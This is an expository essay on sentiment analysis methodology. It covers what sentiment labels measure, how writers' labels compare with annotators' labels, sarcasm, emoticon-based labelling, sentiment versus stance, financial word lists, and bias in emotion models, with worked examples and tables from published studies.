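Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of posts, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then r₁r₂ = 0.48, r₁r₃ = 0.32 and r₂r₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives r₁² = 0.64. If model 1 does better than guessing, r₁ is 0.8 and the model is right 90% of the time. The same steps show that model 2 is right 80% of the time and model 3 is right 70% of the time. If model 1 labels 42% of posts negative, the true share of negative posts is (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 40%. With only two models, there would be one equation and two unknowns.

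Independent errors are a strong assumption for language models, since several models may well mislabel the same post. Egami and Shin therefore assume independence only among posts with similar features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. Models may then share errors as long as these features account for them. To make this assumption more plausible, they suggest using models from different families and randomly varying the prompts. With more than three models, a researcher can also test whether the pattern of agreement fits the assumption.

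In Egami and Shin's simulations, the method gave valid intervals, and adding further accurate models made the estimates more precise. It also performed well on real data where the assumption held only approximately. They present it as a complement to design-based supervised learning, which requires trusted labels but no assumption about the model's errors. They also cite work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows models to share errors in any way. That approach still requires outside information, such as limits on how accurate each model can be, and it gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate.

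Such a test is most likely to miss errors that all the models make in the same way. If every model goes by the literal wording of a post, they will all label "Brilliant service again" and every other sarcastic complaint as positive. Their remaining errors could still be independent, and the agreement between the models would then fit the assumption well. The method would accurately estimate how many posts are negative in their literal wording, whatever the researcher meant to measure.

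## What a sentiment label refers to

A language model that takes every sarcastic complaint literally is still measuring something, namely how positive or negative the wording is. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the researcher means by "positive" and "negative". In sentiment analysis, these words can describe at least five things:

- the event that the text is about, which may be good or bad for somebody;
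- the writer's feeling;
- the writer's attitude to a target, such as a person, a product or a team;
- the wording of the text;
- the reader's reaction to it.

Annotators often don't know which of these to label. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) points out that projects commonly ask only whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. That question works for simple sentences, but annotators label others inconsistently. The table gives one reasonable reading of three of Mohammad's examples and of the commuter's post about her cancelled train.

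| Sentence | Event | Writer's feeling | Writer's attitude | Wording | Reader's reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" | Good for France, bad for Germany | Positive | Probably positive towards France | Positive | Depends on the reader's team |
| "Russia lost to Finland" | Good for Finland, bad for Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Negative | Depends on the reader's team |
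| "The war has created millions of refugees" | Negative | Unknown | Unknown | Factual, or mildly negative | Probably negative |
| "Brilliant service again" | Negative | Probably negative | Negative towards the railway | Positive | Depends on whether the reader knows about the train |

The sentence about Russia comes from the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where Finland beat Russia at ice hockey. People around the world mostly tweeted that Russia had lost, not that Finland had won. Russia was the host and had a strong hockey tradition, so its defeat was the news. Mohammad doesn't think the people tweeting disliked the Russian team, but a program that looked for negative words near "Russia" could wrongly label their tweets as hostile.

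The writer of the sentence about refugees gives no sign of emotion. An annotator could label it neutral, because it reports a fact, or negative, because the fact is terrible or because the writer is presumably upset about it. An aid agency looking for news of crises would want the label "negative", but a psychologist studying the writer's mood would learn almost nothing from that label.

A writer's feeling can also differ from their attitude. A politician who tweets about a rival's scandal may be delighted by the news but have a low opinion of the rival. In Mohammad's example "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed", the attitude depends on the target. The writer approves of the exposure but disapproves of the lies, and probably of Hillary Clinton too.

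### Two questionnaires

Mohammad proposes two questionnaires to make the task clearer. In the shorter one, annotators classify the speaker's language as positive, negative, sarcastic or mocking, partly positive and partly negative, or neither positive nor negative. They have to ignore their own views and choose the answer they think most people would agree with. "Evolution makes no sense" therefore counts as negative language, whatever the annotator thinks about evolution.

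This scheme mostly keeps the annotator's own reaction out of the label, but it merges the other four possibilities. The instructions list success, admiration and a positive emotional state together as examples of positive language. The French victory counts as positive because of the word "Yay!", and Russia's defeat counts as negative because the sentence describes it as a loss. Sarcasm is a separate answer option, so researchers can decide later whether to count it as negative or analyse it separately.

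The longer questionnaire has four questions:

1. What is the speaker's emotional state?
2. Who or what is the main target of the speaker's opinion?
3. What is the speaker's attitude to that target?
4. How do most people regard the target?

Mohammad's questionnaire separates feeling from attitude, and annotators can answer "unknown" to either question. "Russia lost to Finland" would probably get "unknown" for both. The question about how most people view the target comes closest to labelling the event. Mohammad answers it "negative" for "The war has displaced millions". But when the target is a person, the question is about that person's reputation. For "Hillary has to answer for Benghazi", Mohammad answers "mixed (opposing sides)", because many people view Clinton favourably and many others don't. None of the four questions is about the wording alone, or about how the annotator feels after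 reading the text.

The longer questionnaire takes more work, since annotators may confuse the questions and need some training first. Mohammad did not test the two against each other. A company that wants to know what customers think of its new phone probably needs the longer one, because a customer may write angrily about a delivery firm while praising the phone. The shorter one is enough for a study of how politely people write.

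### Film ratings from writers and readers

Even with a good questionnaire, annotators have to infer the writer's feelings and attitudes from the text. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI systems, defines sentiment as the writer's stance towards the system the post mentions. But its researchers checked their language model's labels against annotators' majority votes on 150 posts, not against the writers' own answers.

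Film reviews allow a direct comparison because the writer also gives the film a score. For *The Rating Game*, Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015) collected 2,000 IMDb reviews, ten by each of 200 writers, with ratings from 1 to 10. They removed reviews that mentioned the rating or were needed as test questions, leaving 1,629. Five crowd workers read each review and guessed how positive it was on the same scale. Three trained annotators did the same for 317 of them.

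On those 317 reviews, the crowd workers' average rating for a review differed from the writer's rating by 0.96 points on average, as did the trained annotators'. About 80% of the averaged ratings were within one point of the writer's, but slightly more than 5% were over two points away. Individuals did worse, with an average error of 1.15 points for crowd workers and 1.05 for trained annotators. The crowd workers' error may be somewhat understated, because Borgholt and colleagues removed workers whose answers to the test questions were too often more than two points from the writer's rating.

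They also trained a simple model to predict ratings from the words in a review. It did better when both the training and test labels came from crowd workers.

| Source of the labels | Model's average error | Error from always guessing the average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers | 1.66 | 2.15 |
| Annotators | 1.31 | 1.85 |
| Writers, with rating distributions matched | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| Annotators, with rating distributions matched | 1.34 | 1.85 |

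Part of the difference arises because annotators' ratings were less extreme than writers', so even someone who always guessed the average would be less likely to make large errors on them. Averaging five people's ratings pulls the result toward the middle, and so does caution. An annotator who thinks the writer's rating was between 6 and 10 can choose 8 and be sure of missing by no more than two points. To allow for this, Borgholt and colleagues selected reviews so that both sets of labels had the same number of each rating. This roughly halved the gap between the model's errors on the two sets, from 0.35 to 0.18 points.

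### Why easier labels may not be better

Borgholt and colleagues suggest that writers' ratings are not the best labels for sentiment analysis. Their suggestion makes sense if the aim is to measure the text's sentiment, but it doesn't follow that annotators' ratings are closer to what the writer thought.

Suppose a writer gives a film a 9 but spends the whole review complaining about the ending. Annotators read the complaints and give it a 6. A model that predicts 6 matches the annotators' label but is wrong by three points about the writer's opinion. The annotators' ratings are easier to predict because annotators based them on the same words that the model uses. But being easy to predict doesn't make a label a good measure of the writer's opinion, since the number of exclamation marks in a review would be even easier to predict.

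In one experiment, Borgholt and colleagues trained the model on annotators' ratings and tested it on writers' ratings. Its error was 1.60, slightly lower than the 1.66 it had after training on the writers' own ratings. Annotators' ratings may have helped because each was an average of five opinions and so contained less random error. A developer who wants to predict writers' ratings could therefore train on annotators' ratings, but should test on writers' ratings.

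A writer's rating records an attitude to a target, such as a film, so it is also not a direct measure of feeling. Somebody can leave the cinema miserable and still give the film a 10 because it was meant to be sad.

### Newer comparisons with writers' own labels

The 2015 model only counted words, so its errors are a poor guide to what a current language model could do. More recent studies of emotions have also found a large gap between writers and readers.

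Li and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people to compare writers' labels with outsiders'. The writers chose the emotions in each post from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six annotators and five language models then labelled the same posts. Averaged over the emotions, the F1 score against the writers' labels was 0.28 for annotators who differed from the writer in at least two of age group, gender and race. It was 0.32 for annotators who shared all three, and 0.40 for the language models. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

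Readers identified the writer's feeling best when the post contained an explicit word such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts with few clues, because even a better reader cannot recover a feeling that the text does not reveal. For example, one writer introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Many writers also chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional.

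However, the writers may not have been reporting their feelings. Li and colleagues asked them which emotions each post expressed, which is partly a question about the text. They sometimes asked months after the writers had written the post, so the writers could have misremembered. Some labels looked careless, but Li and colleagues kept them because nobody could check what the writers had felt.

The SemEval-2026 Task 2 competition used people's ratings of their own feelings. Service workers in the United States answered the question "How are you feeling?" in a short essay or a list of words, then rated how pleasant (valence) and how energetic (arousal) their feeling was. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall among 25 teams, which used GPT-5. Its predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.667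 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. These results are fairly strong, but the workers had been asked to write about their feelings, unlike most people who tweet about a train.

In another part of the competition, teams predicted how a person's feelings would change by the next entry. Hryhoryeva and colleagues' best models for this task used the person's earlier ratings and learned something about each person's usual pattern, without using the text. A person's last few ratings predicted the next change better than anything the models extracted from the writing.

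Labels from observers can also be a poor basis for predicting feelings. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained emotion recognition models on outside observers' labels and tested them on speakers' reports about themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for valence and about 0 for activation (also called arousal). When the content was personally significant to the speaker, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Observers' labels may therefore be a reasonable proxy when people talk about something that matters to them, but a poor one for everyday remarks.

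### The reader's own reaction

The emotion an annotator sees in a text may differ from the one they feel. A German fan who reads "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" will perceive joy but feel disappointed. Shmueli (2022), in *NLP Data Collection*, calls the first the perceived emotion and the second the induced emotion, and finds that most existing datasets label perceived emotion.

Shmueli collected labels for induced emotion from reaction GIFs, the short silent animations that people post in reply to a message. A reader who replies with a clip of slow applause, for example, supplies a label without being asked. The labels are therefore easy to collect, and they come from readers in real conversations. But people choose a GIF for others to see, so it may show how they want to appear rather than how they felt.

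*Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026) uses labels that came directly from readers. Participants browsed the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu on their own phones or computers for a week. Each day they collected ten posts that made them compare themselves with someone better off, ten that made them compare themselves with someone worse off, and ten that did neither. The labels record the participants' immediate reactions, regardless of what the posts' writers intended.

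Two other young users of the platform later labelled 210 of the posts. They chose "no clear comparison" for 20.4% of the posts that had made the original reader feel worse off and 17.0% of those that had made the reader feel better off. The researchers kept the original labels. This is reasonable here because a post can make one student envious and leave another indifferent without either being wrong, so each label describes one reader's reaction rather than the post itself.

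### Emoticons as automatic labels

Emoticons seem to let researchers collect writers' feelings without asking anyone. A program searches for tweets that contain ":)" or ":(" and labels them positive or negative. Go, Bhayani and Huang built a well-known dataset of tweets this way at Stanford in 2009. Researchers call this approach distant supervision because a rule supplies the labels, without a person reading each example.

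Felbo, Mislove and colleagues extended the method to 64 common emojis and 1.246 billion tweets in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*. They trained a model to predict which emoji a tweet contained, and this training helped it achieve the best results of its time on eight benchmark datasets for emotion, sentiment and sarcasm. Emojis are clearly related to what researchers want to measure, even if individual labels are often wrong.

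Labelling tweets by their emoticons limits the dataset to people who use emoticons, and to the occasions when they do. The dataset would include "Missed my bus :(" but not "The 8.15 has been cancelled three times this week and I want a refund". A model trained on such tweets may learn the language of mild, friendly disappointment better than the language of serious complaints. If the labelling rule covers only happy and sad faces, the dataset also has no neutral tweets, so the model must classify a timetable announcement as either positive or negative.

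An emoticon used as a sentiment label may not show how the writer feels. Someone who writes "You forgot the attachment again :)" may be annoyed and using the smile to sound polite, but the tweet still gets a positive label. This error is systematic, so adding more tweets labeled the same way will not correct it, and testing on other tweets with emoticons will not reveal it. To detect it, a developer needs to test the model on a random sample of ordinary tweets with labels from another source.

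### Tweets that datasets leave out

Datasets with human labels can also be selective, because researchers often remove the tweets on which annotators disagreed. *Sentiment Analysis* (Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) reports that this can exclude over 30% of the labelled tweets. In a dataset about a debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, 1,087 of 3,238 tweets (33.6%) had less than two-thirds agreement, and most later studies left them out. Another dataset, STS-Gold, includes only the tweets on which all three annotators agreed, which excluded 794 of 3,000 (26.5%).

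To find out how this affects test scores, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues collected labels from five annotators for each of 7,026 tweets. They trained a simple classifier to sort tweets into positive, negative and objective, then tested it separately at each level of annotator agreement. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the three classes.

| Annotators who agreed | Share of tweets | Classifier's F1 |
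| --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 34.4% | 0.80 |
| Four | 29.7% | 0.68 |
| Three | 28.0% | 0.53 |
| Two or fewer | 7.9% | Not tested |

The classifier scored 0.67 on all the tweets with a usable majority label. A developer who tested it only on unanimous tweets would report 0.80. Its users would be disappointed, because they cannot remove the difficult tweets in advance without asking five people about each tweet, and the classifier is supposed to save them that work.

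Removing disputed tweets also raises the dataset's share of objective tweets. Among the unanimous tweets, 78% were objective, compared with 50% of the tweets on which only three annotators agreed. A dataset of only unanimous tweets would therefore make people on Twitter seem less opinionated than they were.

Averaging labels can hide disagreement between annotators even when a project keeps every tweet. In the SemEval-2017 competition, the organisers averaged the five annotators' answers when no three of them agreed. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues point out that a tweet that two people called strongly positive, two called strongly negative and one called neutral would end up as "neutral", the same label as a tweet that nobody found emotional.

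Kenyon-Dean and colleagues propose a separate class for "complicated" tweets. They had given annotators this option, but a majority chose it for only 62 tweets. The choice was unanimous for just one, whose writer complained that an iPhone was big and hard to use but still liked it. The researchers combined the 62 tweets with the disputed ones and retrained the classifier with four classes. Its F1 on complicated tweets was 0.16, and its average F1 over all the classes fell to 0.51. Most of that drop came from including the new class, since the average for the other three was still 0.63.

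They also argue that the disagreements are not simply human error, since the classifier did worse on tweets with less agreement. This is weak evidence, because careless labels would also lower the scores. Some of the tweets are more convincing. One writer was "really missing the food my family makes", and two annotators called the tweet positive, two negative and one objective. The writer probably feels sad, but their attitude to the food is warm. All five annotators may have understood the tweet and answered different questions about it. Mohammad's longer questionnaire might settle this, because it has separate questions about feeling and attitude.

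### Intended and perceived sarcasm

A sarcastic text can get opposite sentiment labels depending on whether the label records what the writer meant or how a reader understood it. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, argue that both are worth measuring. A company that wants to know what customers think needs to know when they meant to be sarcastic, while a platform looking for hate speech also has to consider how different readers will understand a post.

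To collect intended sarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it in plain language. After quality checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. In one sarcastic tweet, the writer thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The writer explained that the author had berated them there and accused them of lying about having a flight to catch, which nobody could have learned from the tweet.

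Three annotators then labelled some of the tweets without seeing the explanations. Their majority vote missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). It also marked 111 tweets as sarcastic, of which 50 (45%) had not been meant that way. Unlike the 30%, the 45% depends partly on the mix of tweets. The survey asked for three times as many non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic ones, which gave annotators many chances to mistake a non-sarcastic tweet for a sarcastic one.

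Models did much worse on these tweets than on earlier datasets. The best one had an F1 of 0.364, although the same type of model had reached 0.874 on tweets labeled by hashtag. Some of the drop may come from a difference in how common sarcasm is, because F1 depends on it. A program that called every tweet sarcastic would get 0.67 on a dataset where half the tweets were sarcastic, but only about 0.30 on this one. This difference can't explain the whole drop, however, since the annotators' majority vote scored 0.616 against the writers' labels.

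The hashtag #sarcasm also comes from the writer, but searching for it misses sarcasm that asking writers can find. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets contained it or the other hashtags that researchers usually search for. People probably add the hashtag mainly when they expect readers to miss the sarcasm. For an older dataset, researchers removed the hashtags before showing the tweets to annotators, who labelled 58% of the tagged tweets as not sarcastic. The annotators may have been right about some of these, since people can also use the hashtag to complain about sarcasm.

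Models can perform differently on the two kinds of label. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes models that used the writer's earlier tweets as well as the tweet being classified. These models achieved the best results at the time on a dataset with hashtag labels, but not on one with annotators' labels. One would expect this if a writer's history helps to reveal what the writer meant but has less influence on how strangers read a single tweet.

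Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020), in *Reactive Supervision*, collected labels for both intended and perceived sarcasm automatically. Their program searches for replies that contain the words "being sarcastic", then uses the pronoun in the reply to identify the earlier tweet it refers to. If someone writes "I was just being sarcastic!", the program labels that person's earlier tweet as intended sarcasm. If the reply is "She was just being sarcastic!", the label is perceived sarcasm, because it comes from a reader. The program discards the conversation if more than one tweet could fit.

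In 48 days, this method produced 10,300 examples of intended sarcasm and 4,700 of perceived sarcasm. Shmueli and colleagues checked 600 by hand and found that 97% to 98.5% were correct, depending on the pronoun. The people who supplied the labels took part in the conversations, so they knew more about them than a hired annotator would.

A classifier was 70.3% accurate at telling these sarcastic tweets from random ones, compared with 86.6% on an older hashtag dataset. Shmueli and colleagues suspected that the older dataset was easier because its sarcastic tweets came from all over the world, while its other tweets came from users near Prague. When they combined their sarcastic tweets with the older dataset's non-sarcastic ones, accuracy rose to 89.4%. The classifier had probably learned to recognise where people were tweeting from.

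The newer method also has a selection problem. Of the 10,300 tweets with intended sarcasm, 9,065 came with a reply from someone who had missed the sarcasm. People seldom explain their sarcasm when everyone has understood it. If all the commuter's followers knew that her train had been cancelled, nobody would take "Brilliant service again" as praise. She would have no reason to explain it, and the program would not find her post.

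## Drawing conclusions about the world from sentiment scores

People usually use sentiment models to learn about something other than the text itself. A council wants to know whether residents support a plan, and an investor wants to know what will happen to a share price. Both have to assume that the tone of what people write is linked to the thing they want to know about, but that link can be weak or even reversed.

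Suppose a council plans to close the town library, and residents start a campaign to save it. People write 1,000 posts about the campaign in its first week. Then the council's leader says that readers can buy their own books, and people write 2,000 posts the next week.

| Type of post | Sentiment | Week 1 | Week 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For the campaign, fond of the library | Positive | 400 | 400 |
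| For the campaign, angry with the council | Negative | 200 | 1,200 |
| Against the campaign, pleased with the council | Positive | 200 | 200 |
| Against the campaign, angry about the cost | Negative | 200 | 200 |

The share of negative posts rises from 40% to 70%, while the share in favour of the campaign rises from 60% to 80%. Someone at the council who watched only the sentiment chart would conclude that the town was turning against the campaign. A better sentiment model would not help, because every post in the table already has the right sentiment label. The 80% figure also does not show how many residents support the library, since the extra posts may all come from a few dozen angry people.

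### Sentiment and political stance

Political scientists have compared sentiment with stance, the writer's attitude to a particular target, in three collections of American political text. The two differed much more in some collections than in others.

The first collection concerned the Women's March of January 2017, a set of protests in many cities against the incoming Trump administration's agenda. An earlier team had scored 2.5 million tweets about the march with VADER, a word list designed for social media. The tweets were more positive than tweets on other topics, which the team took as a sign of broad support. The political scientists labelled 20,000 of these tweets by hand for sentiment and stance, and found only a weak correlation between the two. A supporter might write a positive tweet about the inspiring crowds, or a negative one about her fear of losing her rights.

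They then trained a classifier on the stance labels and ran it on the earlier team's data. They found even more support for the march than the sentiment scores had indicated, and a tweet in negative language was more likely to come from a supporter than from an opponent. So the earlier team was right that most tweets favoured the march. But the sentiment scores understated the link between users' ideology and their approval, which could lead a researcher to think the march appealed to a wider range of people than it did.

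The second collection contained 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump. The survey asked what about American politics made people feel proud, hopeful, angry or worried. Answers about pride and hope counted as positive, and the rest as negative. These sentiment labels are crude, since a calm answer about what makes someone angry still counts as negative. The stance labels are better than most, because they came from what the same people said about Trump elsewhere in the survey rather than from a reader's guess.

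Sentiment and stance had a correlation of 0.51 in these answers. The best model trained on sentiment labels had an F1 of 0.875 on sentiment but 0.724 on stance. The same type of model had an F1 of 0.854 on stance when trained on stance labels.

The worst case was a set of tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018, when a professor accused him of sexual assault. Nearly everybody was angry, his supporters about the accusation and the delay, and his opponents about him. The correlation between sentiment and stance was 0.03. The best sentiment model had an F1 of 0.954 on sentiment, but none of the sentiment models did much better than guessing on stance. The same type of model reached an F1 of 0.938 on stance when retrained on stance labels.

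The political scientists also used each model's output to test whether conservatives were more likely to approve of Kavanaugh. According to both the hand labels and the stance model, conservatives were much more likely to approve of him. According to the best sentiment model, ideology made no difference and hardly anybody wanted him on the court. A researcher who had checked only how accurately that model recognised sentiment would have had no reason to doubt these results.

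### Negative words in company reports

Finance researchers have used sentiment scores for decades, often calculating them by counting negative words. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested a popular Harvard list of negative words, drawn from psychology and sociology, on 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They judged that 73.8% of the words counted as negative were not normally negative in a financial report. These included "tax", "cost", "capital", "liability" and "vice", which appeared in these reports mostly as part of "vice-president".

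Some of these mistakes do more harm than others. Nearly every company mentions "tax", so counting it as negative mainly adds noise. But "mine" appears mostly in the reports of mining companies, and "cancer" is common in those of drug companies, so a researcher comparing industries could wrongly conclude that gold mining companies were unusually pessimistic. In one mining company's 1999 report, "mine" made up over a quarter of the words counted as negative.

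Loughran and McDonald made their own list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance, such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". They also made a list of positive words, but expected it to be less useful, because companies often describe bad news by negating a positive word, as in "did not benefit", but seldom describe good news by negating a negative word.

To see whether the negative lists captured anything that mattered to investors, they compared each company's share of negative words with its stock return, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date. Returns showed no clear pattern with the Harvard list, but with the new list, they got steadily worse as the share of negative words rose.

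The gap between the lists disappeared when Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to words that appear in most reports. The Harvard list's worst mistakes mostly involved very common words, so this change removed much of their influence. With either list, the regressions accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in returns, even with company size and other facts included. Buying shares in companies whose reports had few negative words and selling shares in those with many did not produce a statistically significant profit over the following year.

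### Labelling news by its tone or by the share price

Investors who want to predict prices could label news by the price changes that follow it. *FinMarBa* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2025) argues for this with a news item about a company whose half-year loss had grown from €2.3 million to €4.8 million. Annotators labelled the item negative, but the share price rose the next day, perhaps because investors had expected a bigger loss.

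The item comes from Financial PhraseBank, a standard dataset of about 5,000 sentences. According to *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), the dataset's annotators were told to rate each sentence by the short-term price reaction they expected, although the dataset contains no prices. So "negative" in financial text can mean that the wording is gloomy, that a reader expects the price to fall, or that the price did fall.

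Lefort and colleagues labelled 61,252 headlines by the price changes that followed them. GPT-4 extracted the headlines from Bloomberg's daily market summaries and picked the shares, currencies or other assets each one concerned. A program then compared the asset's price change the following day with its daily changes over the previous five years. A headline counted as positive if the change was above the 60th percentile, negative if it was below the 30th, and neutral otherwise.

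They say this removes human bias, and they offer the mix of labels as evidence of quality. About 42% of the headlines were positive, 31% negative and 26% neutral, which they consider closer to how markets behave than PhraseBank's 28%, 12% and 59%. But the mix is almost no evidence that the labels are good. The cut-offs would produce roughly 40%, 30% and 30% even if the headlines had no connection with the prices, because 40% of all days lie above the 60th percentile.

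Labelling by price also introduces errors. A company may announce excellent results the day before a war breaks out, and the headline about them will get a negative label. Lefort and colleagues, some of whom work for the investment technology company Ai For Alpha, accept that headlines may not be the only cause of price movements. One headline can also concern assets that move in opposite directions. For example, Lefort and colleagues linked "Dollar Slumps Amid Worldwide Manufacturing Improvement" to both a dollar fund and a fund of global shares.

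*How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (2026) applies a compromise to company filings. A program learns which words are negative from the returns or price swings that followed earlier texts, rather than using a list fixed in advance. Loughran and McDonald had decided against using returns to choose their words. They feared that managers would learn which words hurt the share price and stop using them, and they thought a long general list would be harder to avoid.

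A sentiment tool can agree with human readers without being the best predictor of prices. Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, tested five tools on posts from X about companies facing lawsuits from their shareholders. They compared the tools with one person's labels for 400 posts, then correlated each tool's daily scores with the next day's abnormal return, the part of a share's return that market-wide movements don't explain. Higher scores mean more negative posts, so a negative correlation means that more negative posts tended to precede worse returns.

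| Tool | Agreement with the annotator (κ) | Next-day correlation, three categories | Next-day correlation, graded scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku | 0.74 | −0.023 | −0.038 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.45 | −0.006 | −0.027 |
| Loughran and McDonald's word list | 0.21 | −0.006 | −0.026 |
| VADER | 0.17 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| FinBERT | 0.08 | −0.047 | −0.029 |

FinBERT agreed with the annotator barely more often than expected by chance, but it had the strongest next-day correlation when the tools labelled each post only as negative, neutral or positive. FinBERT's developers had trained it on Financial PhraseBank, so it may have learned something about price reactions that readers of the posts did not label. When the tools gave graded scores, Claude Haiku had the strongest correlation. All the correlations are tiny, and Aravinthakshan and colleagues did not test whether the differences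 between tools could be due to chance. The ranking also depended on which days they included. It would be rash to choose a trading tool by the correlations in this table or by its κ.

### Scores without a definition

Many users of sentiment analysis never specify what they are measuring. *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 189 papers on sentiment analysis. Sixty of them applied it to practical questions, most often in health, followed by government. Only two of these defined sentiment. Another 62 presented models or datasets, and only two of those gave a definition.

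Some of the others at least described their general approach, but together they used most of the possible meanings of a sentiment label, from the wording of a text to its author's feeling. A hospital could reasonably record "Terrified of needles but so glad I got the jab" as fear, approval of vaccination, or both. If its software gives the text a score near zero, nobody can tell which of these the score was meant to measure.

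Venkit and colleagues gave several short sentences to TextBlob, a free sentiment tool. "I am a tall person" scored 0.00 and "I am a beautiful person" scored 0.85, while "I am a black person" scored −0.16 and "I am a blind person" scored −0.50. None of these sentences expresses a complaint. If a charity used the tool to compare blind and sighted people's satisfaction with its services, blind people might seem less satisfied just because they mentioned being blind.

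The survey ends with a list of questions for developers, including how they define sentiment, who will use the system and whether they have tested it for bias. Venkit and colleagues also want standard measures, so that researchers can compare results. Shared terms would help, but a single measure would probably not suit both a hospital trying to identify frightened patients and a ministry trying to identify opponents of vaccination.

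### Politicians' names

A model's scores can depend on names even when its labels are clearly defined. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, tested a Polish model they had built. Twenty annotators, all psychology students, had labelled 10,000 texts, mostly from social media, for the emotions they read in them. Given only the names of 24 well-known politicians, the trained model scored them between 42 and 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more positive.

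After controlling for gender, the names of politicians from the opposition groups scored about 3 to 6 points higher than those from the ruling United Right coalition. The researchers then removed the 459 training texts that mentioned any of the politicians and retrained the model. The gaps shrank to between 1 and 4 points, and the remaining pattern was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

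Plisiecki and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the annotators' politics. All fifteen annotators who answered two questions about their views supported gay people's freedom to live as they wish. But politicians from Confederation, a far-right party, scored as well as the rest of the opposition, which looks more like dislike of the government than left-wing bias. It is also possible that people wrote angrier posts about those in power and that the annotators labelled them correctly. Removing the posts shows that they caused much of the gap, but not whether it came from what the posts said or how they were labelled.

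Either way, the model, like the one that missed one railway's sarcastic complaints, is unreliable for some comparisons. It could make a newspaper that mostly covers the government seem more negative than one that mostly covers the opposition, even if both write in the same dry style.

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest word lists as a more neutral alternative, because annotators rate the words one at a time, without political context. That should help with politicians' names, which are not on such lists. But word lists don't solve the problem in general, since TextBlob also relies on one by default, and the Harvard list includes words that reflect a company's line of business rather than its mood.

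### Which event caused the feeling

In the library example, knowing what people were angry about would help. Researchers who study emotion triggers, also called emotion causes, try to identify the event or remark that led to a feeling. If most of the new anger followed the council leader's comment about buying books, the council would have less reason to think people were tired of the campaign.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion*, Singh, Caragea and Li (2023) asked whether models use triggers when they label emotions. They took 900 short texts from hurricane tweets, a network for cancer survivors and Reddit. Three linguistics students saw each text with its emotion label and highlighted the words that described the trigger. The students agreed very well, with an average κ of 0.91, though they did not have to decide what the emotion was.

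The researchers then had three language models name the emotion and list the words that mattered most. For EmoBERTa, a smaller model trained to recognise emotions, they estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three sources.

| Model | Naming the emotion | Overlap between important words and triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.65–0.68 |
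| Llama 2 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.25–0.28 |
| Alpaca | 0.71–0.76 | 0.23–0.25 |
| EmoBERTa | 0.34–0.48 | 0.18–0.21 |

Llama 2 usually identified the right emotion but picked the wrong words as its trigger. The words the models picked were more closely related to the text's topic than to the trigger. A model that has learned to associate hurricane tweets with fear may then label "The hurricane missed us, everyone's fine" as fear, and a chart of its labels would show fear rising as the danger passed.

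GPT-4's result may be too favorable because the prompts included worked examples in which the important words were the annotated triggers. The model could partly copy that pattern, and the overlap was much lower without examples. The words a model lists as important may also differ from what determined its answer, and all four models are now old.

Newer work looks for the causes of emotions in conversations. In *Generation or Judgement?* (2026), a valid cause can be an event, a statement, a behaviour or a clue in the context. The model has to find the line that contains the cause, and that line may be the emotional remark itself.

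In *CLUE*, Wu, Wu and Goldwasser (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to quote earlier parts of a conversation as evidence before it answers. In one of their examples, someone reacts to news of an extravagant gift with an exclamation that the original model labels as anger. The trained model cites the speaker's earlier, playful use of the same phrase and correctly chooses surprise.

Training raised the model's F1 for emotions from 0.43 to 0.65 on Chinese messages like those it had trained on, and from 0.56 to 0.59 on English dialogue. Most of that gain did not depend on the reward for using evidence, since a version that Wu and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers reached 0.61 and 0.59. On 825 emotional lines with annotated causes, the version also rewarded for using evidence mentioned a cause more often than the original model and was better at naming the emotion. This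 doesn't prove that finding the cause produced the better answer, since a model can mention a cause without using it to choose the emotion.

People also read the models' explanations in 50 cases. Both models were right in 22 of these, so accuracy could not distinguish them there, but the trained model tied its answer to something specific in the conversation 95.5% of the time, and the original model only half the time.

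None of these methods can find a trigger that is missing from the text. The commuter's "Brilliant service again" doesn't mention a train, so a model could at best look up the timetable.

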